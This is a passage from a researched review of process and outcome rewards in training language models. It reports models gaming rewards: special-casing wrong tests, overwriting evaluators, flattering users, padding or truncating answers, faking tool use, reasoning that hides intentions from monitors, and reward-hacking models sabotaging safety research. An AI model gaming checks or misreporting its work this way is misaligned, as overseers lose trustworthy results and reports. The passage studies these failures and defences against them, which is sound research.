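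The PRM's judgment was only moderately good. When the filter removed the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores, it caught about 66% of those in which Claude, acting as a judge, had found flawed reasoning. Removing half at random would have caught 50%. The effect on reasoning after training was also modest. Claude found flaws in 8% of right answers on test problems after training with the outcome reward alone, and in 6% after training with the filter. It had found flaws in 26% of right answers in an earlier sample from the 7-billion-parameter model before training. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that most of the improvement in reasoning came from rewarding right answers.

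Other methods keep step scores in the reward but limit their effect. *HaPRL* (2026), a method for training models to search through images, multiplies the outcome score by the process score. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward however good its steps are, and the reward for a right answer depends on how the model found its evidence. If every attempt at a question succeeds, an outcome reward gives all of them an advantage of zero, but the product can still favour the better-supported ones. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead centres the step scores of wrong solutions on zero, so that fluent but wrong solutions gain nothing as a group.

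Another approach builds the outcome into the step scores. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) train a model to estimate h(t), the probability that a solution goes irrecoverably wrong at step t, given that it was sound until then. The reward for the step is log(1 − h(t)), and the rewards for a solution add up to the logarithm of its estimated chance of being right. Padding a solution with harmless steps therefore doesn't raise its total. The total is still the model's estimate, not a check of the answer, so two solutions with the same answer can earn different totals.

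Zhang and colleagues also compared an ordinary ORM and PRM trained on the same data. When these picked from 128 finished solutions to MATH problems by a small Qwen model, the PRM was right 54.6% of the time and the ORM 49.2%. In beam search, the reward model discards unpromising solutions before they are finished, so step scores should help most there. With 100 samples, the PRM and the ORM both reached about 58%, and the method that links steps to the outcome reached 63%.

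### When the process is the product

In the studies discussed so far, a user could take the answer and ignore the working, but the steps of a proof are part of the output.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and another, the verifier, to grade them. The verifier reads the problem and the proof, lists any flaws, and gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. At first, its reward depended on how closely its grades matched those of human experts. A verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving the right grade, even if it had invented the flaws it listed.

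To close the loophole, the researchers trained a meta-verifier to check whether the flaws listed by the verifier exist and justify its grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier produced those quality scores, so the rise isn't independent evidence that the analyses improved.

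The model that writes the proofs must also grade its own work. If its response has the right format, its reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the grade the model gives itself, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. With a fatally flawed proof, the model earns up to 0.24 by admitting the flaw and nothing by claiming full marks. With a proof that deserves 0.5, an accurate self-assessment can bring the total to 0.62, while a claim of full marks brings at most 0.50. The model profits from candour about flaws that the verifier can see. But if the verifier overlooks a gap and gives the proof full marks, a model that points out the gap and gives itself 0.5 earns at most 0.88 instead of 1.

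Grading became harder as the proofs improved, so Shao and colleagues gradually automated it. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every reported flaw. A low grade stood only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses behind it. This process fully replaced human graders in the last two rounds of training. Human experts then marked the finished system's best proofs. They found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The system used a lot of computing power to get these results, refining a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds and checking each proof 64 times.

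With a formal proof checker such as Lean, training needs no learned grader. The model writes its proof in a programming language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows by the rules. The checker examines each step but gives one verdict on the whole proof, so a proof with a single gap fails just as a worthless one does. The verdict doesn't depend on how the model found the proof. Lean can't check proofs written in ordinary prose, so *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels grounded in Lean to train a verifier that takes only natural language as input.

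### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Reward models can themselves reach right answers by bad reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models used as judges, which compare two responses to a request, give reasons and name the better one. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that people preferred. o3 pointed out that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini cited the chosen response's emojis and its claim that its ads were under 100 characters, but didn't check the claim.

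The researchers split human experts' reasons into separate points and calculated the share that each AI judge's reasons matched. The best of the 19 models matched only about 40%. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its score for reasons was almost 50% lower. The paper calls this deceptive alignment. That term more often refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another aim later, and these results could occur without that kind of deception.

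Wang and colleagues then trained judges in two ways that differed only in the reward. One reward depended on the verdict alone. The other multiplied the verdict's score by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones.

| | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons matched | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

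During training, judges trained on reasons and verdict-only judges became almost equally good at predicting the human verdicts. But the judges trained on reasons scored higher on two other benchmarks, averaging 82.9% against 76.8% for a smaller model and 84.6% against 80.3% for a larger one. They also made better reward models. A model trained against one of them scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for a model trained against a verdict-only judge. On difficult general prompts, the difference was about two points, which is within the margin of error.

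These results are good evidence that rewarding the process can improve outcomes on new tasks. But the reward still has to include the verdict, because when the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judges gave verdicts that contradicted them. The method also needs human reasons for comparison, and it gives no reward for a valid point that no expert mentioned. Even when a judge's reasons match the human ones, that doesn't prove that those reasons determined its verdict.

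### Why the studies disagree

Uesato and colleagues found little difference between a PRM and an ORM, but Lightman and colleagues found a large one. They point to their stronger base model, harder problems and far greater number of labels. The number of labels probably does not explain the whole difference, because step labels did better in their controlled experiment even with one solution per problem. The difficulty of the problems may matter more. On grade-school problems, an ORM learned to recognise sound steps from final answers alone, so step labels could add little.

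The study of 14 subjects is easier to interpret because the same researchers, using the same methods, reproduced the PRM's advantage in mathematics but found that it disappeared in other subjects. A difference in method therefore can't explain the change. But the subject, solution length and source of the labels all changed together, and the study can't fully separate their effects.

Tasks also differ in how often bad reasoning leads to a right result. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that this was very rare when models solved problems from MATH, but frequent when they judged which of two responses was better. A judge that guesses is right half the time, so a right verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning, and a process reward can help judges more than it helps models solving math problems. Estimates for mathematics vary, however. Ye and colleagues' figure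 of 26% comes from a small model before reinforcement learning, and they used a different judge to look for flaws.

By this reasoning, step labels should also have helped with the ten-choice questions, since a blind guess is right one time in ten. They may have shown no benefit because the researchers scored only the final answers. Under that scoring, a PRM that rejects a lucky guess loses a right answer and gains nothing for detecting the bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues would have missed the main difference between their systems if they had scored only final answers.

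DeepSeek's rejection of PRMs is consistent with Lightman and colleagues' results, because the two groups needed a scorer for different purposes. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to choose among solutions from a model that had never trained against it. DeepSeek needed a scorer that would stay accurate while a model was trained to raise its scores. Ye and colleagues found a similar difference with a single PRM. Including its scores in the reward lowered average accuracy for all three models, while using it only to choose training examples usually raised average accuracy.

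## Experiments that keep the output fixed and change how it was reached

Ye and colleagues' filter dropped correct answers with poorly rated steps, because training on a correct answer can still give a model bad habits. Researchers can test this by training models on outputs that are all acceptable and varying how they were reached. Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a chosen set of rollouts. Training only on rollouts with honest outputs works much like an outcome reward of 1 for honesty and 0 for cheating, except that the discarded rollouts have no effect on the model.

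### Learning to cheat from honest programs

In 2025 researchers tried to make a model cheat more by training it only on honest programs. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, a test required the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A correct program fails that test. To pass, a program has to special-case the test, which means checking for those particular inputs and returning the wrong answer, 20.

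The system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the task, told the model to pass every test, special-casing the wrong ones if necessary, or it would get no reward. Under this prompt the model special-cased a test in 28% of its attempts, according to a language model acting as judge. The researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem, selected honest ones, filtered out any remaining cheating and inspected the results by hand. This left 146 attempts, each with written reasoning and an honest program.

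They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini separately on two versions of these rollouts. One version kept the original prompt, and the other left it out, so that the same reasoning and programs appeared to answer a neutral request. Afterwards they gave both models new problems of the same kind.

The model trained with the original prompt cheated less than it had before training. The model trained without that prompt cheated significantly more, nearly as much as a third model trained only on cheating rollouts. The comparison with the third model is less striking because that model's training data kept the prompt that encouraged cheating, so it may have learned mostly to follow instructions.

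The model mentioned a test case in half of the reasoning traces that led to honest programs. In 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that one of the tests was wrong. In the problem about the minimum, it considered "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations" before it wrote a correct program. In another problem, it said it would return the first of three numbers in certain cases to satisfy a wrong test, but then wrote an ordinary program that returns the largest. An outcome reward gives that program the same score as an identical one written with no thought of cheating. Most of the reasoning was more innocent than this. Of ten traces that one of the researchers drew at random, two were clearly suspicious and one was borderline.

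### Why honest work might teach cheating

The researchers' main explanation is that training reinforced the reasoning along with the program. Fine-tuning could reinforce the reasoning more than the program. For each token in an example, it raises the model's internal score for that token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose a remark about satisfying the tests has a probability of 0.6 under the original prompt and 0.05 under the neutral one. The push towards it is then 0.4 under the original prompt and 0.95 under the neutral one. If an honest program already has a probability of 0.9 under the neutral prompt, the push towards it is only 0.1. The model therefore learns mainly to think about tests, and because its programs tend to follow from its reasoning, it special-cases more tests.

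This account fits the results of training other models on the same rollouts without the original prompt. GPT-4o cheated more after training than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training, cheated less. This would be expected if honest programs were less probable for them and training pushed harder towards those programs. But every model cheated more when trained without the prompt than when trained with it.

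A model can pick up a trait from text written by a model with the same starting parameters, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. It can't easily explain why the effect also appeared in other models, but it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest.

One objection is that the filter may have missed some cheating. The researchers replied that with only 146 examples, they could read many closely. They found and removed two or three cheats the judge had overlooked. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model reasoned and then picked one of two programs, so no judge was needed to tell which choice was honest.

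One or two missed cheating examples are an unlikely cause of the rise in cheating in the experiment with honest programs, although a few can do damage in other conditions. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on another model's solutions to an arithmetic puzzle. The filter kept every solution that passed the tests, including the 1.2% that passed by tampering with the test or the problem. During later reinforcement learning, several models that had not cheated without this fine-tuning learned to do so, and two ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. But right after fine-tuning, those models almost never cheated, although the data contained nearly 200 cheating examples. In the experiment with honest programs, cheating rose after fine-tuning alone.

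The effect of changing the prompt is harder to separate from the effect of the reasoning. Developers already generate text under a special prompt and train on it without the prompt, so that the model behaves as if the prompt were still there. Surprisingly, the effect here persisted after the researchers removed every output in which the model did what the prompt encouraged. The two versions of the training data contained the same reasoning and the same programs, so the reasoning alone can't explain why one model cheated more and the other less. The versions differed in whether the prompt gave the model a reason to think about passing tests.

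An obvious next experiment is to train on the programs without the reasoning, or with the reasoning rewritten, which the researchers agreed would be valuable. One of them also predicted that choosing examples that mentioned the tests half as often would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Until someone runs such experiments, the claim that the reasoning passed on the habit is plausible but unproven.

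Even then, the result would apply only to the written reasoning. A training update makes text more likely through whatever parameter change does so most easily, and that change may not strengthen the hidden computation that first produced the text.

The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's frontier models cheat. They worry more generally that if some kind of training makes a model reason more about gaming its reward, the model may game more afterwards, no matter how accurately the scorer detects gaming.

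### Reversing the prompts

If a model cheats more after writing responses under a permissive prompt and training on them under a neutral one, reversing the prompts might make it cheat less. Largely the same team turned this idea into a method called recontextualization, which they presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference.

For the programming task with the leaked file, the method could instruct the model not to look for existing fixes. The scorer would still reward any program that passes the tests. Before the update, the training code would replace the instruction with one that allows the use of existing fixes. If the model derived its program, it would learn to derive programs even when it is allowed to copy. If it copied the program despite the original instruction, the update would reinforce copying only as a response to an instruction that allows it.

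*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that recontextualization prevented models from learning four kinds of gaming: overfitting to the evaluation criteria instead of giving a good answer, special-casing wrong tests, overwriting the function that evaluates the code, and flattering the user.

The contrast between the two prompts was essential in the experiment on evaluation criteria. Users asked GPT-4.1-mini for a piece of writing and said how they would grade it, for instance by counting keywords, and training used the best-scoring of 50 responses. When the researchers used one prompt throughout, gaming increased whether that prompt encouraged gaming, discouraged it or didn't mention it. A general invitation to overfit, added only for the update, worked better than one that described the specific trick, so developers may not need to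 foresee exactly how a model will game their reward.

The evidence for one further use, reducing deception, is weaker. The team trained a model against a lie detector that caught 70% of lies, with a reward that made undetected lying the best strategy. Switching prompts reduced deception, but the team later discovered that the switch had pushed many responses outside the range of changes that the training method allows, so those responses had no effect on the model. Switching to random prompts worked about as well. At least part of the benefit therefore came from weaker training rather than from what the prompts meant.

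Recontextualization also has drawbacks. When the team trained a model with a reward that partly favoured flattery, it scored roughly 55.5% on a test of following precise instructions with the method and 57.6% without it, probably because the altered examples often show the model ignoring what its prompt encourages it to do. The method also has little to fix when the reward is accurate. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization cut it to 6.0%.

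### Giving the model permission

Another group of experiments keeps the output fixed and changes what the user asked for. They concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. For example, models that learn to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisited a dataset in which the insecure code is the same but the user requests it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. In earlier work, models trained on this version had not become broadly misaligned. Training on the same code apparently had different effects because the assistant was helping the user in this version and betraying them in the other.

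The difference was less complete than it had seemed. Dubiński and colleagues asked unrelated questions in a format that resembled the training requests, with a mention of preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code almost never did. With GPT-4o the effect was tiny, at 0.3%.

Inoculation prompting applies the same principle deliberately. During training, developers add a prompt that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that one general prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on three narrow datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each.

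Anthropic tested the method in reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models in the study that were trained with a system prompt presenting cheating as acceptable still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. The reward was the same with or without the prompt. Using this prompt was the most reliable of the remedies Anthropic tried.

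Jose and Stastny reproduced the result with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass these tests by hardcoding the expected answers or by ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. With a prompt stating that cheating was "considered aligned behavior in this case", they scored about the same on tests of broader misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

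The researchers also tried to give the model this view of cheating beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents in which cheating helps developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended that view when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than cheating models that had received neither this preparation nor inoculation. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. At least with this model and this amount of training, stating the view in the prompt during the update reduced misalignment, while training the model to profess it beforehand did not.

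Results with other models are less clear. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute with open models and open training software. The models consistently learned to cheat but became misaligned only inconsistently. A prompt that asked the model to cheat gave the highest average misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. Replying to a reader's question about this, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to support much of a conclusion.

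Inoculation can also leave a bad behaviour in the model that certain prompts still trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that lead it to adopt Adolf Hitler's persona when a request has a certain format. Without inoculation, the trained models gave Hitler as their name in 31% of answers to such requests. When the training included the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models almost never did so when tested without the prompt. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

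Those examples came from outside the model, whereas in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own rollouts. To imitate that more closely, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. With the prompt restored after training, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. A second model also benefited from training on its own answers, but a third did not.

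### Habits passed from teacher to student

Koghuashvili's experiment on motivated reasoning, published in November 2026, also shows that checking outputs can fail to screen out a habit. The teacher, a version of the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, was trained to prefer gambles to guaranteed options and sometimes rationalised its choices. The teacher and the original model each wrote three sets of examples: dilemmas in which either option was allowed, dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option, and a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with such a rule. Koghuashvili then trained a separate copy of the original model on each of the six sets.

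Students could learn to rationalise even from the dilemmas in which either option was allowed. A filter for rule violations would have passed every one of those examples. The habit also transferred to a Gemma model and a Llama model, so it did not depend on the student and teacher sharing their starting parameters.

This is weaker evidence about reasoning than it may appear, because the outputs weren't strictly fixed. A teacher trained to prefer gambles will probably choose them more often, so its students could have learned from its answers as well as its excuses. An experiment would have to match the answers and vary only the reasoning to separate the two effects.

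*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found a similar problem with filters. It examined a version of Gemini that was sometimes confused about the date and that resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed both traits, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. Other examples from the original teacher probably carried the traits too, and the new teacher's responses may have counteracted them. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data let a trait survive filtering.

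### Scoring the process or changing the context

These experiments support the argument that a right output can strengthen a bad habit. They don't show that a process reward would prevent this, because none of them used one. They changed the prompt or the teacher, and the methods that reduced gaming or its side effects did not change the reward.

| Method | Prompt while the model writes | Prompt during the update | Effect |
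|---|---|---|---|
| Training on honest programs | Encourages passing tests by any means | Neutral | More cheating, except in models that already cheated often |
| Recontextualization | Discourages gaming, or neutral | More permissive | Less gaming |
| Inoculation in reinforcement learning | Permits cheating | Permits cheating | Cheating continues, usually with less broad misalignment |

The reasoning behind the honest programs shows how hard it would be to design a good process reward. A scorer that deducted points whenever the model discussed the tests would penalise half of the rollouts, even though reading the tests is part of ordinary programming. It would also penalise the 20% that usefully noticed a wrong test, which would teach the model to keep quiet about broken tests. The scorer would have to penalise only plans to special-case, and its designers would have to decide how to score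 reasoning in which the model considers such a plan and rejects it. One of the researchers acknowledged that the results seem to favour training against a monitor that reads the reasoning for suspicious intentions, but added that this is "the forbidden technique", since a model may respond by hiding its intentions.

The deduction could also remove useful examples. The same 146 rollouts made GPT-4o-mini more honest when the original prompt was kept. Their effect depended on how well the prompt accounted for the reasoning, and a scorer that judged the reasoning without the prompt would miss that.

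Changing the context therefore has better direct evidence behind it. Developers need only a general idea of what might go wrong and don't have to decide which individual rollouts were dishonest. One way to do this, inoculation, limits how far a bad behavior spreads, so a developer who used it on the programming task would still have a model that copies from leaked files. The other, recontextualization, aims to stop the copying, but if almost every successful rollout copies, the model has few honest examples to learn from under any prompt.

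A fair comparison would train several copies of a model on the same set of rollouts with honest outputs, scoring the reasoning for some copies and altering the prompts for others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring how much each pressure in reinforcement learning contributes to a trait becoming more common. With such measurements, developers could check whether talk of tests spreads in a model's reasoning because it helps the model earn reward or only because it accompanies work that does. In the second case, changing the prompt might remove it with little loss of reward. If the model needs such reasoning to earn reward, training would favor keeping it or no longer writing it down.

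## Training runs against learned step scorers

A PRM's mistakes matter more when developers use its scores as the reward than when they only use them to choose among finished solutions, because each training update makes the model more likely to write whatever the PRM overrates. DeepSeek's engineers avoided PRMs partly for this reason, but other researchers have trained models against them and recorded what the models learned.

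### Rising scores, wrong answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. The reward was a PRM's score, with no check against the correct answers. They used two openly available PRMs. The Skywork PRM estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so they used its score for the last step. The Qwen PRM is trained to locate the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score.

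| PRM | Reward during training | Accuracy on the training problems | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed reasoning |
| Qwen | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% | One opening sentence |

The paper's summary reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but its detailed account of the Skywork run reports only that the reward passed 0.8.

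With the Qwen PRM, the model ended up giving the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical mistakes.

With the Skywork PRM, the model wrote full solutions, and Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the higher score came from style. They had the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition reworded without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average. The trained model's scored 0.641 before rewording and 0.472 after, so rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. This figure assumes that the rewording left the reasoning intact. The other 57% isn't necessarily due to better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero.

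Tests on existing solutions had given little warning of this. Before the training runs, Tiwari and colleagues edited thousands of solutions and compared the scores before and after. Rewording, lengthening or shortening a solution changed its score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, which suggested that the PRMs were insensitive to style. Training may have produced stylistic patterns that ordinary solutions rarely contain. The small Skywork PRM used in training may also have been more sensitive to style than the larger version used in the editing tests. One result from those tests does fit what happened later. Inserting a false assumption into a solution lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average, but the larger Skywork PRM's by only 0.15.

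The experiment is limited because a model this small solves almost no AIME problems. Even an outcome reward would have had few right answers to reinforce, and the researchers did not train a comparison model with one. Their runs show that PRM scores can rise without any improvement in the answers, but not that training against a PRM always fails. A stronger model on easier problems did improve for a while.

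### Adding step scores or taking the worst

The stronger model comes from *Stop Summation*, which compares two ways of turning step scores into a reward. The usual way adds them up, so each step gets credit for its own score and those of all later steps. A padded wrong solution can then outscore a correct one, and credit also goes to the wrong parts of a solution.

Suppose a PRM scores a five-step solution as in the table below. For simplicity, the credits leave out the subtraction of a group average.

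| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans an approach | 0.8 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| 2. Plans further | 0.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| 3. Calculates correctly | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 4. Calculates wrongly | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 5. Concludes from the error | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

With the sum, training makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, even when the calculation is correct. A model can therefore raise its reward by planning and never calculating. In practice, one model asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression wrote seven headed steps about which identities to apply and never substituted a number.

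The minimum rule values a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including that one gets its score as credit, because those steps led to it, and later steps get nothing. The rule is easy to add to existing software. The program multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight before adding them up as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Steps with lower scores get larger weights, and a smaller T puts more of the weight on the worst step. The main experiments use T = 0.1, at which the weighted scores in the example add up to about −0.59, close to the minimum of −0.6. The total stays within the range of a single score, however many steps the model writes.

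The researchers trained their PRM on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| PRM scores, summed | About 30% after 80 updates |
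| PRM scores, minimum | 49.3% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% |
| PRM minimum, plus right answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training with the sum of the step scores as the reward collapsed after 25 updates. With the minimum score instead, the process reward model (PRM) did as well as checking answers, and the model being trained reached the same accuracy on one benchmark with about 30% as many updates. This is good evidence that a PRM can speed up learning.

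The combined reward's lead is less certain. For this model, nearly all of it comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined reward scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three methods average between 45% and 46%. The combined reward also did best with the other two models, though by smaller margins. All final scores come from the best version saved during training, so they don't reflect anything that went wrong afterwards.

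### Saying less

With the minimum rule and no answer checks, PRM scores kept rising after update 270 while the share of right answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. *Stop Summation* reports that every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually ended this way.

The paper attributes this problem to the PRMs' left-to-right scoring, in which each step's score depends only on the question and the text so far. A polite remark at the start of a response isn't an error, and the PRM scores it before the later text can show that there is no solution.

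The Qwen PRM that rewarded a single opening sentence also used the lowest step score as the reward. Adding a step can never raise the reward under this rule, so a model can do better by stopping early. If an opening sentence scores 0.99 and the weakest step of a serious attempt scores 0.6, stopping after the opening sentence gets a higher reward. Multiplying the steps' probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues did to choose among finished solutions, has the same bias towards short answers.

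Using only the last step's score, as with the Skywork PRM, doesn't automatically favour long or short solutions, but it makes the reward depend on a single estimate, which fluent writing can inflate. The Skywork and Qwen runs can't show how much the scoring rule mattered, because the PRMs also differed. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the two failures mainly to one PRM having learned to estimate success and the other to find mistakes.

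Models can also exploit how the software divides a solution into steps. In *Stop Summation*, a new step began at every blank line. One version of the training method penalised solutions with more steps, and the model responded by leaving out blank lines. The PRM then received a whole solution as one step, so it could not score the steps separately.

Checking some answers helps, but not if the step scores dominate the reward. When the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM scores in the combined reward, training went well for 360 updates and then collapsed within five. The first sign was a few long, highly repetitive solutions. They ended in the right answer, so the answer check accepted them, and the PRM's training data contained no such repetition. The researchers then used a program that detects repeated text to deny these solutions credit for their answers, but the model learned to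 repeat itself in different words, which the program didn't detect.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar defence for one calculus problem whose answer is 117. A response gets 1.0 for the right answer and 0.6 for 118, the result of one particular oversight. Any other response gets the PRM's score. Because models often repeat early steps that earn partial credit, the PRM also flags circular reasoning, and a flagged response loses 0.3 unless its answer is right. A correct solution therefore gets full reward whatever its steps look like, but the designers had to know the answer, the likely near miss and the likely way of gaming the score in advance.

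Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that each term added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit, and that a single reward at the end is harder to game because there are fewer ways to do it. The PRM runs support the first claim. Whether the second holds depends on the task. In the programming task, the model can game an outcome reward only by using the leaked file, but doing so earns full marks.

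### Repeated critiques

Models can also game process scores in other kinds of work. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trains AI judges to criticise two responses and name the better one. A judge receives a reward of 1 for the right verdict, and a bonus if its main criticisms match those of human experts closely enough. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, measures the match.

At first the researchers measured only recall, the share of the human criticisms that the judge also made. The judge learned to make too many criticisms, since a longer list covers more of the human ones. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The researchers then switched to F1, which also accounts for precision, the share of the judge's criticisms that match a human one.

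That worked for longer, but late in training the judge began repeating identical criticisms. Its process score rose unreasonably while its verdicts became less accurate. Repetition could raise precision if the scorer counted each copy as a separate match. A judge with one matching criticism and three others has a precision of 25%, but stating the matching one seven times would raise it to 70%. The researchers now instruct GPT-5-mini to check for repeated arguments first.

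In the final method, the judge gets the bonus only when its verdict is right. This removes the reward for good criticisms with a wrong verdict, but it doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and the bonus adds another 1. A judge that is right 80% of the time and earns the bonus in 30% of those cases averages 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. If it learns a trick that lowers its accuracy to 70% but earns the bonus in 90% of the cases it gets right, it averages 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33.

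The process score still improved the judges' average on seven benchmarks. Judges trained with both the process score and the condition on verdicts averaged 64.8%, compared with 62.8% without the condition and 61.6% without the process score.

### Tool calls for show

A research agent is a model that answers questions by calling tools such as web search. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how such agents can earn reward for tool calls whose results they ignore. Training usually rewards correct answers and properly formatted calls, so a model that already knows or correctly guesses an answer can run a search, ignore the results, and still earn both rewards.

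Ma and colleagues trained DeepResearcher, an existing agent design, with more tools than it originally had. The agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages it finds. The researchers interpret this as a sign of gaming, though an agent might also prefer web search because it works. In a more revealing test, they replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information it wanted and moved on to the next point. The researchers report that this happened consistently, but they give one example and no rate.

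The remedy requires the agent to begin each step by declaring whether the last tool result was helpful and, if so, which documents it used. The agent earns reward for a correctly formed declaration that cites real documents. It could earn this by citing any document it had received, so the training program also tests the declaration. If the agent called the result helpful, the program swaps the cited documents for text on an unrelated topic and rewards the fall in the agent's probability of answering "yes". A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns a reward of 0.7. If the agent called the result unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in that probability. A third part of the reward depends at first on whether the cited documents support the final answer. As the agent improves, this part depends more on whether the answer is correct.

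This makes the declaration harder to fake, because the reward depends on how the agent responds to a change the training program makes. The new agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly on one training dataset and 78.0% on the other, while DeepResearcher, with the same tools, answered 61.7% and 67.4%. When a search returned only the word "content", the new agent reported finding nothing relevant and tried another tool. Part of its lead may come from an earlier stage in which it imitated research sessions written by GPT-5, although an agent trained only by imitation did much worse than both.

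Another limitation is that the test checks only whether the agent's verdict on the documents depends on their content, not whether its answer does. An agent could learn to judge documents accurately and still answer from memory.

### Consistent, but with what?

Many of these failures would make sense if PRMs mostly score solutions on their internal consistency. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this by having reward models choose the best of several solutions when given the original question, no question, or a question from a different problem. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

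| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 16 solutions | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
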